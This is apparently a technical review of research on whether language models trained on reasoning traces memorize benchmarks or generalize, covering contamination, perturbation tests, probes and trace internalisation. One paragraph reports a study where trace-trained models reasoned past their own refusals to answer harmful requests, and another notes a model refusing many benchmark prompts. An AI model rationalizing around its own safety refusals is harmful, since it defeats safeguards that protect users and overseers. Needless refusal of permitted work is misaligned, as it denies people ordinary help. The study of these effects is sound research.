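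The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Tests of 2026 models mostly change the form of a problem but not its mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised AIME problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the word order or interleaving two problems, and told the models how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and the worst open-weight model lost an average of 54% of its accuracy. But a model that undid the disguise could then recognize a well-known problem and recall its answer, so these results measure the ability to handle awkward text more than reliance on memory.

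Typos raise a similar problem. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions fell from 97% to 82% when researchers swapped letters in the text. Some of the questions may simply have become hard to read.

Changing the names and numbers in school maths problems now has little effect on accuracy, even for older models. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports drops of 0.7 to 4.6 points for three open models on new versions of 100 GSM8K templates. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' success. The models could still have memorised the templates, since the test reuses them, and the paper notes that even the new versions may have been in the pretraining data.

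Small drops in accuracy on altered problems are also hard to interpret because models don't answer even the same question consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 136 sets of four related questions that people find easy. The models could solve nearly all of them given several attempts, but often failed on a repeat of the same question or on a slight variation. A perturbation test should therefore run the original problem as often as the altered one, and count only the extra failures on the altered version.

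### Questions that leaked into the training data

A direct test for verbatim recall is to give a model the first part of a benchmark question and let it continue. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and then solved it correctly.

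| First 60% of each question | Exact completion, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct answer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Exact completion, Llama 3.1-8B | Correct answer, Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, from May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The Qwen model failed to guess the missing text of questions from LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. The contrast with its results on MATH leaves little doubt that MATH questions had leaked into its training data. But the model still did well on recent tests when given the full questions, so leakage inflated its scores on older tests but doesn't explain all of its ability.

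The leak helps explain why several groups found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models on MATH even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, whereas Llama models did not improve. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on arithmetic expressions that a program had just generated. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random ones gave no reliable gain, and inverted ones quickly made the model worse. This counts against some people's earlier conclusion that almost any reward could bring out a model's reasoning.

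They also explain how random rewards could strengthen a memorized solution. The algorithm limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel out except at these limits, where the net push is back toward the old value. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it stays roughly where it was. For one that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward push at the lower limit remains, so tokens the model was already confident about, including those of a memorized solution, become more likely.

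The base model did worse on MATH with the official chat format than without it, and much of the apparent gain from training was a return to the score it could already achieve without the format.

This also affects the evidence on trace training, since many experiments used Qwen2.5 students and tested them on MATH or AIME 2024. Given the first 60% of each question's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions but none from AIME 2025, which makes AIME 2025 the safer test. The s1 student's improvement on AIME 2025 after training on better traces is therefore more convincing than a similar rise on AIME 2024. A model can sometimes guess how a question ends even without a leak. When Wu and colleagues supplied the first 80% of the AIME 2025 questions, Qwen completed five of the 30 and Llama three.

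Completion tests also miss questions that leaked in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", which pose essentially the same task as a test question. For example, one test task is to write a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a program that does this with different names and a different structure. They found duplicates for all the questions in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of those from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

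Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on traces that Claude Opus 4.5 had written for half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which consists of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On ZebraLogic, which consists of logic puzzles, it rose by 11.5 points on the half used for training and 6.5 on the other, so about 5 points depended on having seen the particular puzzles. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed the same. The researchers call this shallow generalization because the model learned to solve a type of question rather than memorizing single ones, but learned little beyond that type.

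Their comparison tests are imperfect. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the one for MuSR, barely above guessing, and might not have improved regardless of what it had learned. Still, holding back half of a benchmark clearly doesn't guard against template recall. Even rare duplicates can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that duplicates make up about 4 in every 10,000 training items, and synthetic duplicates at that rate raised scores on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points.

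### New combinations and new lengths

Researchers can know exactly what a model has been trained on if they use a small artificial language. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models on two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The training traces showed two operations applied in a row, with the intermediate string written out.

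Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their models got 100% of the traces and answers right on combinations of operations seen in training. When training included every combination except one, the models got 0.01% right on the missing one, although they had practised both of its operations. They wrote the reasoning correctly and then gave a wrong answer. In another test, models trained on only one order of two operations faced the reverse order. They always wrote the steps wrongly, in the familiar order, but got the right answer because the order of these operations doesn't affect the result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often padding or trimming them to four.

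The models' small size alone does not explain the failures. Zhao and colleagues have since found similar failures in models with up to 3 billion weights that they trained from scratch, and in existing models with 8 and 14 billion that they fine-tuned. The narrow training is a better objection than the models' size. With only two operations, a model can fit the training data perfectly by learning three combinations separately, and nothing in the data favours a general rule for combining them. The model learned the new combination quickly when examples of it made up just 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, which suggests that it already had most of what it needed. Yuan and colleagues, who used 25 functions and reinforcement learning, trained a model that could handle longer combinations than it had practised.

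Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems on a scale from 0 to 1, then with probability 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and this bound stops being informative once the training and test problems differ a lot. If all the training strings have four letters and all the test strings have five, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The bound is therefore consistent with failure on new lengths but doesn't predict it.

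In fact, training on short traces can produce a procedure that keeps working for longer. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed a simplified attention network that learns to fit a linear formula to data. Its training traces record K steps of gradient descent, a method that starts with every unknown at zero and improves the estimate a little at each step. With M training problems, D unknowns and L data points per problem, the network learns the exact step, and can repeat it well past K, if

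(M / D) × (K − 1) > max(1, D / L)

For 100 unknowns and at least as many data points, training would require more than 100 problems if each trace has two steps, and more than 25 if each has five. One-step traces never suffice, because the first step always starts from zero and doesn't show how to improve any other estimate. With too few traces, the errors can grow quadratically or exponentially as the network continues, even if its first steps look fine. The formula holds for large problems and a very simple network, so it gives no threshold for language models. In that simple setting, though, enough short traces do teach the network a procedure it can continue for more steps than the traces show.

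### Whether fine-tuning on traces generalizes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) by changing the rules after training. In a card game where the model combines four cards to make 24, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the directions changed from compass points to left and right. The prompt stated the new rule in both tasks. All the trained models started from the same partly fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion weights.

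| Accuracy under the new rule | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The fine-tuned model had clearly become tied to the old rules, but it is less clear whether it had memorized its examples. Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a model that had learned a general method for the old rule would also fail when the rule changed. Reinforcement learning improved the card-game score by only 3.5 points, and most of that gain depended on letting the model check and revise its answer several times. It failed when the researchers skipped the initial fine-tuning, and it couldn't restore the performance of a model that had already been fine-tuned too much.

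In April 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues replied in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that the result depends on the length of training, the quality of the data and the capability of the base model. They point out that Chu and colleagues didn't use long traces. In their main experiment, they trained a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion weights on 20,480 correct mathematics traces. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics but hardly at anything else, as earlier studies had found. Over eight passes, its scores in several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended well above where they had started.

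| Training data for the 14-billion-weight model | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Long mathematics traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same written-up solutions, without the traces | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Long traces from Countdown | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

Repeating examples helped the model generalize here, even though we'd expect repetition to encourage memorization. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 59.9% on the science test after eight passes through 2,500 examples, compared with 46.8% after one pass through 20,000.

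The most surprising result comes from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. Training on Countdown traces raised the model's MATH score from 77.8% to 91.5%, and the model did better on AIME than it did after training on real mathematics solutions without traces. Ren and colleagues think the model learned to search, check and backtrack, then applied those habits to other problems. That would be neither verbatim nor template recall, since the game contains no geometry, programming or science.

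The Countdown traces might instead have worked partly as a cue, as "Okay" did for Olmo-3, leading Qwen3 to write long solutions it could already write or even remember. Qwen3's earlier training included synthetic reasoning data, and Wu and colleagues found signs of memorised benchmark questions in it, as they did in Qwen2.5. InternLM, a 20-billion-weight model that started out weaker, went from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after the same training, which fits the idea that the traces' effect depends on what the model can already do. Repeating the experiment with problems written after Qwen3's release would at least rule out memorised solutions.

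After training on long mathematics traces, the 14-billion-weight model more often reasoned its way into answering harmful requests, for example by deciding that the purpose was educational. Such reasoning appeared in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the solutions alone and 6.3% before training. Leaked test questions can't easily explain this change. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. If they're right, a habit learned from mathematics traces carried over to a very different setting.

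Kabra and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They found that reinforcement learning on fictional questions helped models answer real ones, but fine-tuning on traces did not. Reinforcement learning also worked on harder questions than those in training. However, their models had at most 4 billion weights, and a program wrote the traces from fixed rules. Ren and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model barely improved even with good traces, so the two studies may not conflict.

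Neither supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on traces nor reinforcement learning seems to generalize better in all conditions. With the same 14-billion-parameter base model, questions and number of updates, Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on traces beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, although the two didn't use equal amounts of computation. Fine-tuning on long, correct traces can improve reasoning on new kinds of problem, at least in a base model that is already fairly capable, so "SFT memorizes" is too strong as a general rule.

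### Problems nobody had solved

In 2026, AI systems solved a series of mathematical problems that had been open for years or decades. If nobody had found a proof, the training data can't have contained one, even as a near-duplicate. It almost certainly didn't contain a template for the whole problem either, since mathematicians would have tried it. Solving these problems is therefore stronger evidence against recall than solving new contest questions, which are usually built from familiar techniques.

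A system that produces a new proof could still be recalling its parts. New proofs rely on known theorems and borrow methods from neighbouring fields, and a model trained on most of the mathematical literature may recall a relevant result that the specialists had missed. The original contribution could then lie in choosing and combining the parts, as it does in much of human mathematics. Like Yuan and colleagues' work with composed functions, these results are evidence that models can combine known parts in new ways, here on a far larger scale.

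The solved open problems are much weaker evidence about the effect of training on traces. The systems had also gone through pretraining on general text and reinforcement learning, and nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical system that never trained on traces. We also don't know how many open problems the systems tried and failed to solve, so the solved ones show what is possible but not how reliable the reasoning is.

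The systems also reasoned at length in writing, so their success is evidence about p_written(a | q), the chance of reaching an answer when free to write, but doesn't show what they could do without writing. Testing that would be hard for most open problems, because a proof is a sequence of written steps. It would be possible for a problem with a short answer, such as a number or a small counterexample, but the model would have to give the answer without writing out any steps.

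## Evidence from inside the network

A correct answer to a new problem rules out simple recall, but it doesn't show what the network computed. To find out, researchers trace answers back to training documents, read quantities out of the network's activations, or change an activation and see how the output changes.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Nobody can retrain a large model without each of its training documents in turn, so researchers estimate the effect of leaving one out from the finished model. Let f be the log-probability of the model's response, L(d) the loss on document d, and H a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves as the weights change. Then

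influence(d) ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

Counting document d slightly more heavily in training would move the weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(d). The dot product of ∇f and that movement gives the change in the response's log-probability. An influence of 0.7 would mean the document roughly doubled the response's probability.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the models wrote out their steps as they solved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, found the slope of a line through two points, and solved simple linear equations. Scoring all the pretraining data for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they scored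 a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens).

A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly drew on separate documents. Some of the overlap between reasoning questions seemed to come from the layout of the steps, but the overlap mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

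The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. With the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions there, but found answers to reasoning questions only twice. With the larger model, they found the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they did find the answer to a step elsewhere in the sample, outside the top 500. The highly ranked documents often contained a method instead. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

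This is good evidence that the models had learned something more general than particular sums, but it isn't conclusive. If the models relied heavily on a few rare documents, a random sample would probably miss them. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed such documents for such simple arithmetic, especially since the documents they did find were so relevant. The estimates also treat attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) as fixed, so they cover only part of each network.

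More importantly for synthetic traces, the study did not examine fine-tuning data. It shows that pretraining documents about a procedure can support written reasoning, but not what a later set of traces adds. Because the scores apply to the whole written response, they also provide little evidence about whether the model could reach the answer without writing out its reasoning. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests the value of procedures more directly by training models on abstract procedural data before ordinary text, code or mathematics. This early training improved the models' later learning, so a procedure can be useful even without the facts and wording that usually come with it.

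### Reading a plan before the first step

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. The simplest kind takes a list of activations h and computes

P(property is true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training sets only w and b. If a probe can read 1410 from the activations after the question "47 × 36", the network has probably computed that partial product. But the network might not use it, and a sufficiently powerful probe could do the multiplication itself.

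*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) probed small models trained from scratch on iGSM, the artificial school word problems described earlier. Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, then asks for Y. The solution needs X but not E. The training traces included calculations for only the needed quantities, so even the first line of a trace depends on a choice of what to calculate, with no earlier line to explain that choice.

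The probe predicted whether each quantity was needed, using the network's activations from just after the question and before any of the solution. On 15-operation problems it was right 99.8% of the time. The researchers had to let the probe adjust the input slightly so that they could specify which quantity to test. To check that the probe wasn't computing the answers itself, they ran the same test on an untrained network, where it was much less accurate. Other probes showed that the trained network had computed which quantities depended on which before it reached the question, including quantities that no solution would use.

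The probe's errors also matched the model's behaviour. When Ye and colleagues changed which quantity a problem asked for, the model sometimes calculated an unnecessary quantity on the way to a correct answer. In problems with 15 operations, the probe correctly classified only 105 of 332 such quantities as unnecessary. It classified the other 227 as necessary, using activations from before the model had written anything.

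However, part of this apparent planning could be a simpler habit of working toward the last quantity in a chain, which the standard problems always ask for. Puduppully and colleagues found that when the question changed, most of their model's unnecessary steps still led to that quantity. The probe results are also consistent with this habit. Accuracy at 15 operations fell from 99.8% to 93.4% when the changed question came at the end of the problem, but was 98.5% when it came first. The network can therefore select the steps a question needs, but it falls back on the usual chain when the question comes at the end.

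Even with that correction, the result shows that training on written steps can build unwritten computation into the weights, at least where the traces leave out a step. The traces here showed the calculations but not the choice between them, and the models learned to make that choice without writing it out.

Knowing which steps to take is different from knowing the answer they lead to. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its written reasoning. They used the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 that they had trained with reinforcement learning on 12 kinds of task. In one task, parity, the model must say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. All the digits are in the question, so a model that could count them without writing out the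 steps would have the answer before it started writing.

The answer didn't appear to form inside the network until the model had written out its reasoning. For the smaller model, the probe's accuracy stayed at about 50%, or chance, while the model counted in writing, and passed 90% only after the last digit. On a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the probe could read the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop. When they couldn't write their reasoning, both models scored close to chance on both tasks.

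On easier tasks, the probes did pick up an early signal, which Xu and colleagues describe as a rough impression of the answer rather than a worked-out plan. A failed probe can't prove that information is absent, since another method might have found it, but here the probe results are consistent with the models' own failures. The models seem to have computed the answer as they wrote, rather than writing up one they already had.

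### Changing an intermediate result

Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal representation by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They first trained a more readable copy of parts of the network, made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognizable idea. They used the copy to guess how the model reached an answer, then tested the guess by changing activations in the original.

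Their simplest example asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku could have stored the pair "Dallas" and "Austin", or it could have found Texas first and then its capital. The features suggested that it did both at once. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then took the California features from a similar question about Oakland and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas question, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

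That is strong evidence of a silent intermediate step, because a stored link from Dallas to Austin would have given Austin regardless. The team similarly found that when Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it began the second line. Suppressing them there changed the ending. They found such features in about half of the poems they studied.

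The team reports that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model did. These selected examples show that silent steps occur in an ordinary language model, but not how often.

The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied allows a more precise intervention because it treats each square of the board much like a token. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To choose the knight move because it leads to checkmate, the network has to connect g6 with the rook move two moves later. One part of the network often carries information from the later move's square to the earlier one's. The researchers set that single connection to zero and left about 1.5 million others unchanged. In more than a tenth of the puzzles,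 this cut the odds of the right move by at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 18% would. Removing the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network had a much smaller effect.

The selection of puzzles probably made the effect look more typical than it is. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker for puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

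### Sums without the school method

The steps a network takes internally can differ from those a person would write down. Anthropic's team also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

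*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar mismatches as a reason to think written reasoning may imitate a human method while the network runs a different one. Haiku's explanation came after the answer, though, so it couldn't have helped produce it. If the model had written 6 + 9 = 15 first, later forward passes could have used the 15 to carry the 1. The example shows that a model can learn to describe a method without running it silently, which is the concern when a model trained on reasoning traces answers directly.

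In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in more detail in four pretrained models, including GPT-J, which STaR also used. For each operation, they replaced the activations of individual neurons with those from a different arithmetic problem and measured how much the answer changed. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to account for most of its arithmetic.

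Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Others responded to properties such as whether a number was even. Each rule makes some answers more likely, but none gives the answer alone. For instance, if one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both. A third rule could then distinguish between them. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

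The researchers tested this by switching neurons off. On sums where a rule applied, removing all of that rule's neurons lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points. Most answers were still correct because each sum draws on several rules. In the model Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the rules relevant to a sum, brought accuracy close to zero. Pythia's developers had published versions from throughout its training, and the same was true of the earlier ones, so the rules hadn't replaced an exact method that the model learned first.

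How a model splits up numbers may encourage this. In the Llama model, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the digits needed for column addition are never separate inputs. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models which read one digit at a time might work differently. The researchers also looked for patterns that people would recognize, so they might have missed others.

If trace training builds on arithmetic like this, the model may follow a trace's procedure only by moving from one written line to the next. A student model can learn to write 47×30=1410 and then 47×6=282, getting each product from a collection of narrow rules, as long as the calculation on each line is small. This would also explain why a model can reliably write out long multiplication but fail when it has to answer directly, since it would never have learned to use an unwritten result in the next calculation.

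### Silent steps and a shortcut

Whether a network can learn to chain results without writing out the steps seems to depend on its training data. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer network from scratch on short chains of additions and subtractions, with answers but no written steps. A problem might be a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, followed by a request for c. As in iGSM, only the remainder after dividing by 23 counted.

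When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the network solved every test problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had trained on problems of at most five steps. The researchers swapped in activations from a slightly different problem, one place at a time. The places where this affected the output moved steadily along the equations and up through the layers, as they would if the network finished one step before starting the next. Changing the numbers but keeping an intermediate result the same had little effect beyond that step. When the researchers blocked the network's access to earlier equations, it could no longer solve the problems.

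For the purposes of this report, that is a silent step-by-step procedure. A new network trained on problems with their equations in random order did not learn it. That network still got every two-step problem right, but only about 40% of five-step ones, and its mistakes were consistent with stringing the numbers together without working out the intermediate values. In the example above, this shortcut gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. If the second equation is b = 9 − a instead, both numbers inside a have to change sign, and the right answer is 5. The shortcut changes only the first sign, giving 9 − 6 + 2 + 4 = 9.

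| Equations that subtract a variable | Accuracy on five-step problems, random-order training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 3% |

Subtracting a variable barely affected the accuracy of the network trained on a fixed order, even on seven-step problems. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in four large models from 2024 when they asked for direct answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as more equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such subtractions than on three-step problems with two of them, so the number of steps was not the main obstacle. The researchers didn't look inside the large models, and these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do without writing out their reasoning.

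Ordinary text presents facts in varying order, like the random-order training data. Traces are closer to the fixed-order data, since each line usually comes after the lines it depends on. That could make traces good material for learning to work through steps without writing them out, but a student model trained on traces can read each earlier result in the text, so it has little need to learn this.

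### General rules that arrive late

Training for much longer can also turn stored answers into a general rule. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples, performs poorly on new ones for a long time, and then improves quite suddenly. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) cites work in which networks learned to combine facts without writing out the steps only after grokking, and only when the training data contained very many combinations. It also cites evidence that a model struggles to connect two facts that appeared in different paragraphs of its training text.

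In the best-known study of this kind, Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) give a reason why it is hard for a network to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. To find the capital of Dallas's state in one forward pass, a network has to identify the state as Texas in its early layers and then look up the capital of Texas in later ones. If the second fact is stored only in the early layers, the network can't use it, because it has already passed them. A fact that never served as a second step in training may therefore be missing from the later layers. Writing "Texas" avoids this problem, because the next pass starts again from the first layer.

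*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without traces on tasks of this sort. The 12-layer networks learned every basic fact about 1,000 made-up entities, but saw combinations of facts for only 90% of them. The tests used the other 10%.

| Task | Trained with traces | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Following two links between entities | 100% | 0% |
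| Finding the largest or smallest of three | 96% | 91% |
| Sorting three | 92% | 18% |
| Sorting four | 83% | 4% |
| Finding the one that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

The traces didn't help with the last task, even though the lists of candidates in them were 93% correct. The network could write the lists but couldn't pick out the entity they had in common. That final step was still too hard, and the traces didn't break it into smaller ones.

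The learning curves rose sharply, as in grokking. Pengmei and colleagues fitted accuracy after t training steps with

accuracy(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

where L is the highest accuracy the network approaches, t₀ is the point at which it is halfway there, and k sets how steep the rise is. For sorting three entities with traces and plenty of training data, they found L = 0.906, k = 6.45 and t₀ = 55,000. By the formula, accuracy is about 11% at half that many steps and 79% at twice as many. For five entities, t₀ was 118,000.

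Before the rise was complete, the networks often gave the right answer after a wrong trace. More training brought the answers and traces into agreement. On harder tasks, the mismatch was larger and took longer to resolve. A student with too little training might therefore appear to follow its traces while partly relying on a shortcut.

In networks trained on answers alone, a probe could read the answer more easily at each successive layer, as if the network built it up gradually. In those trained with traces, the answer was easy to read at every layer, because the network had already worked it out in the trace in its context. The researchers looked at activations after the trace, so the comparison can't show whether trace training also improved the network's ability to answer without one.

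### What would count as finding the trace's procedure

To show that a model has absorbed the procedure in its training traces, researchers would have to find it using that procedure when it answers without writing out the steps. If the traces taught it to compute 47 × 36 as 1410 + 282, researchers should be able to read both partial products from its activations before it answers 1692, and to do the same for numbers that were not in the training data. Replacing the activations for 282 with those for 292 should then change the answer to 1702. If the model instead estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately, the replacement would have no effect or a different one.

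They would also need to run the test on the same model before it trained on traces and on a copy trained only on answers. Otherwise the procedure could have come from pretraining or from practice at giving the answer. In Llama, for example, the base model already had the backtracking direction, and training on traces only connected it to behaviour.

No study described so far meets the whole standard. The arithmetic network with equations in a fixed order comes closest on the mechanism, but it was not trained on traces. The iGSM models were trained on traces and learned to plan silently, but the traces left out that planning, and the evidence comes from probes without interventions. Xu and colleagues (2026) examined real language models that reason in writing, and on parity they found no sign that the models worked out the answer in advance.

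Simple arithmetic allows an even stricter check. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) fully verified how a small transformer adds numbers digit by digit. The researchers then placed that transformer inside a larger untrained network and trained the combined network on addition and subtraction. It reused much of the original circuit for both operations. A network can therefore contain an exact algorithm and build on it, but nobody has verified a general language model this way.

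The most promising place to look for a trace's procedure is in a model whose trainers took away the written steps. Researchers found partial products in the activations of a small network that learned multiplication as those steps were gradually removed.

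## Training a model to stop writing its steps

Ordinary training on traces does not push a model to work without written steps. Developers can do so by removing the steps during training. Experiments that do this give the clearest proof that a network can learn to carry out internally the steps it previously had to write.

### Deleting the trace from the front

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, call their method stepwise internalisation. They start with a model that has learned to write full traces. They delete the first few tokens of every trace in the training data, train the model further, and repeat this until only the question and the answer remain.

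The trace for 47 × 36 contains the partial products 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1410. Deng and colleagues write every number backwards, units digit first, which makes the digits easier to predict in order. The question is written as 74 × 63, the trace as 282 + 0141, and the answer as 2961.

| Tokens deleted | What the model learns to write after the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 8 2 + 0 1 4 1 = 2 9 6 1 |
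| 1 | 8 2 + 0 1 4 1 = 2 9 6 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 4 1 = 2 9 6 1 |
| 7 | 1 = 2 9 6 1 |
| 8 | 2 9 6 1 |

By the third row, the model still writes 1410 but has to add 282 without having written it. If the trace has m tokens and the first s are gone, the loss is

L_s(θ) = − log p_θ(z_{s+1}, …, z_m, a | q)

When s = 0, this is the ordinary loss on a trace. When s = m, it is −log p(a | q, ∅), so the last stage trains the model to give the answer with no trace, which ordinary trace training does not do.

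Deleting tokens from the end of the trace instead of the start works much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the network can spread the work of the early tokens over all the positions in the question. The work of the last tokens depends on the earlier ones, so the network would have to fit it into the few positions just before the answer.

Training is also fragile, because every deletion abruptly changes what the model has to predict. After each deletion, the researchers reset the optimizer, which keeps a running record of past gradients. In about 2% of cases they also deleted extra tokens, to give the model early practice at the next stage. Accuracy in a seven-digit run still fell to zero at one point before recovering. When they deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, it never recovered. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, yet one learned the task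 and the other failed.

### Long multiplication and school mathematics

The multiplication experiments used GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 117 million weights and 12 layers.

| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full trace | Full trace | Answers alone | Stepwise internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
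| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

Memorized answers can't explain these scores, because there are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers and the training set had only 808,000 examples. The model answered eleven times as fast as the one that wrote its steps. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a network to predict a teacher model's internal activations from the question and gave those predictions to a student model. It reached 97% accuracy on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit numbers.

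With eleven digits, the model could no longer do the task without writing some of the trace. A version that wrote only part of it still got more than 70% right and ran four times as fast as one that wrote the full trace.

Gradual deletion is one of several ways to train a model to multiply without writing its steps. Deng and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion weights that reached 90% accuracy on five-digit multiplication without any traces, and another project that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by mixing short problems with long ones. These methods all move the model from easier problems to harder ones, and shrinking the trace is one way to do that.

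School word problems were harder to internalise. The last column below shows the share of the gap between answer-only and full-trace training that stepwise internalisation closed.

| Model on GSM8K | Full trace | Answers alone | Stepwise internalisation | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
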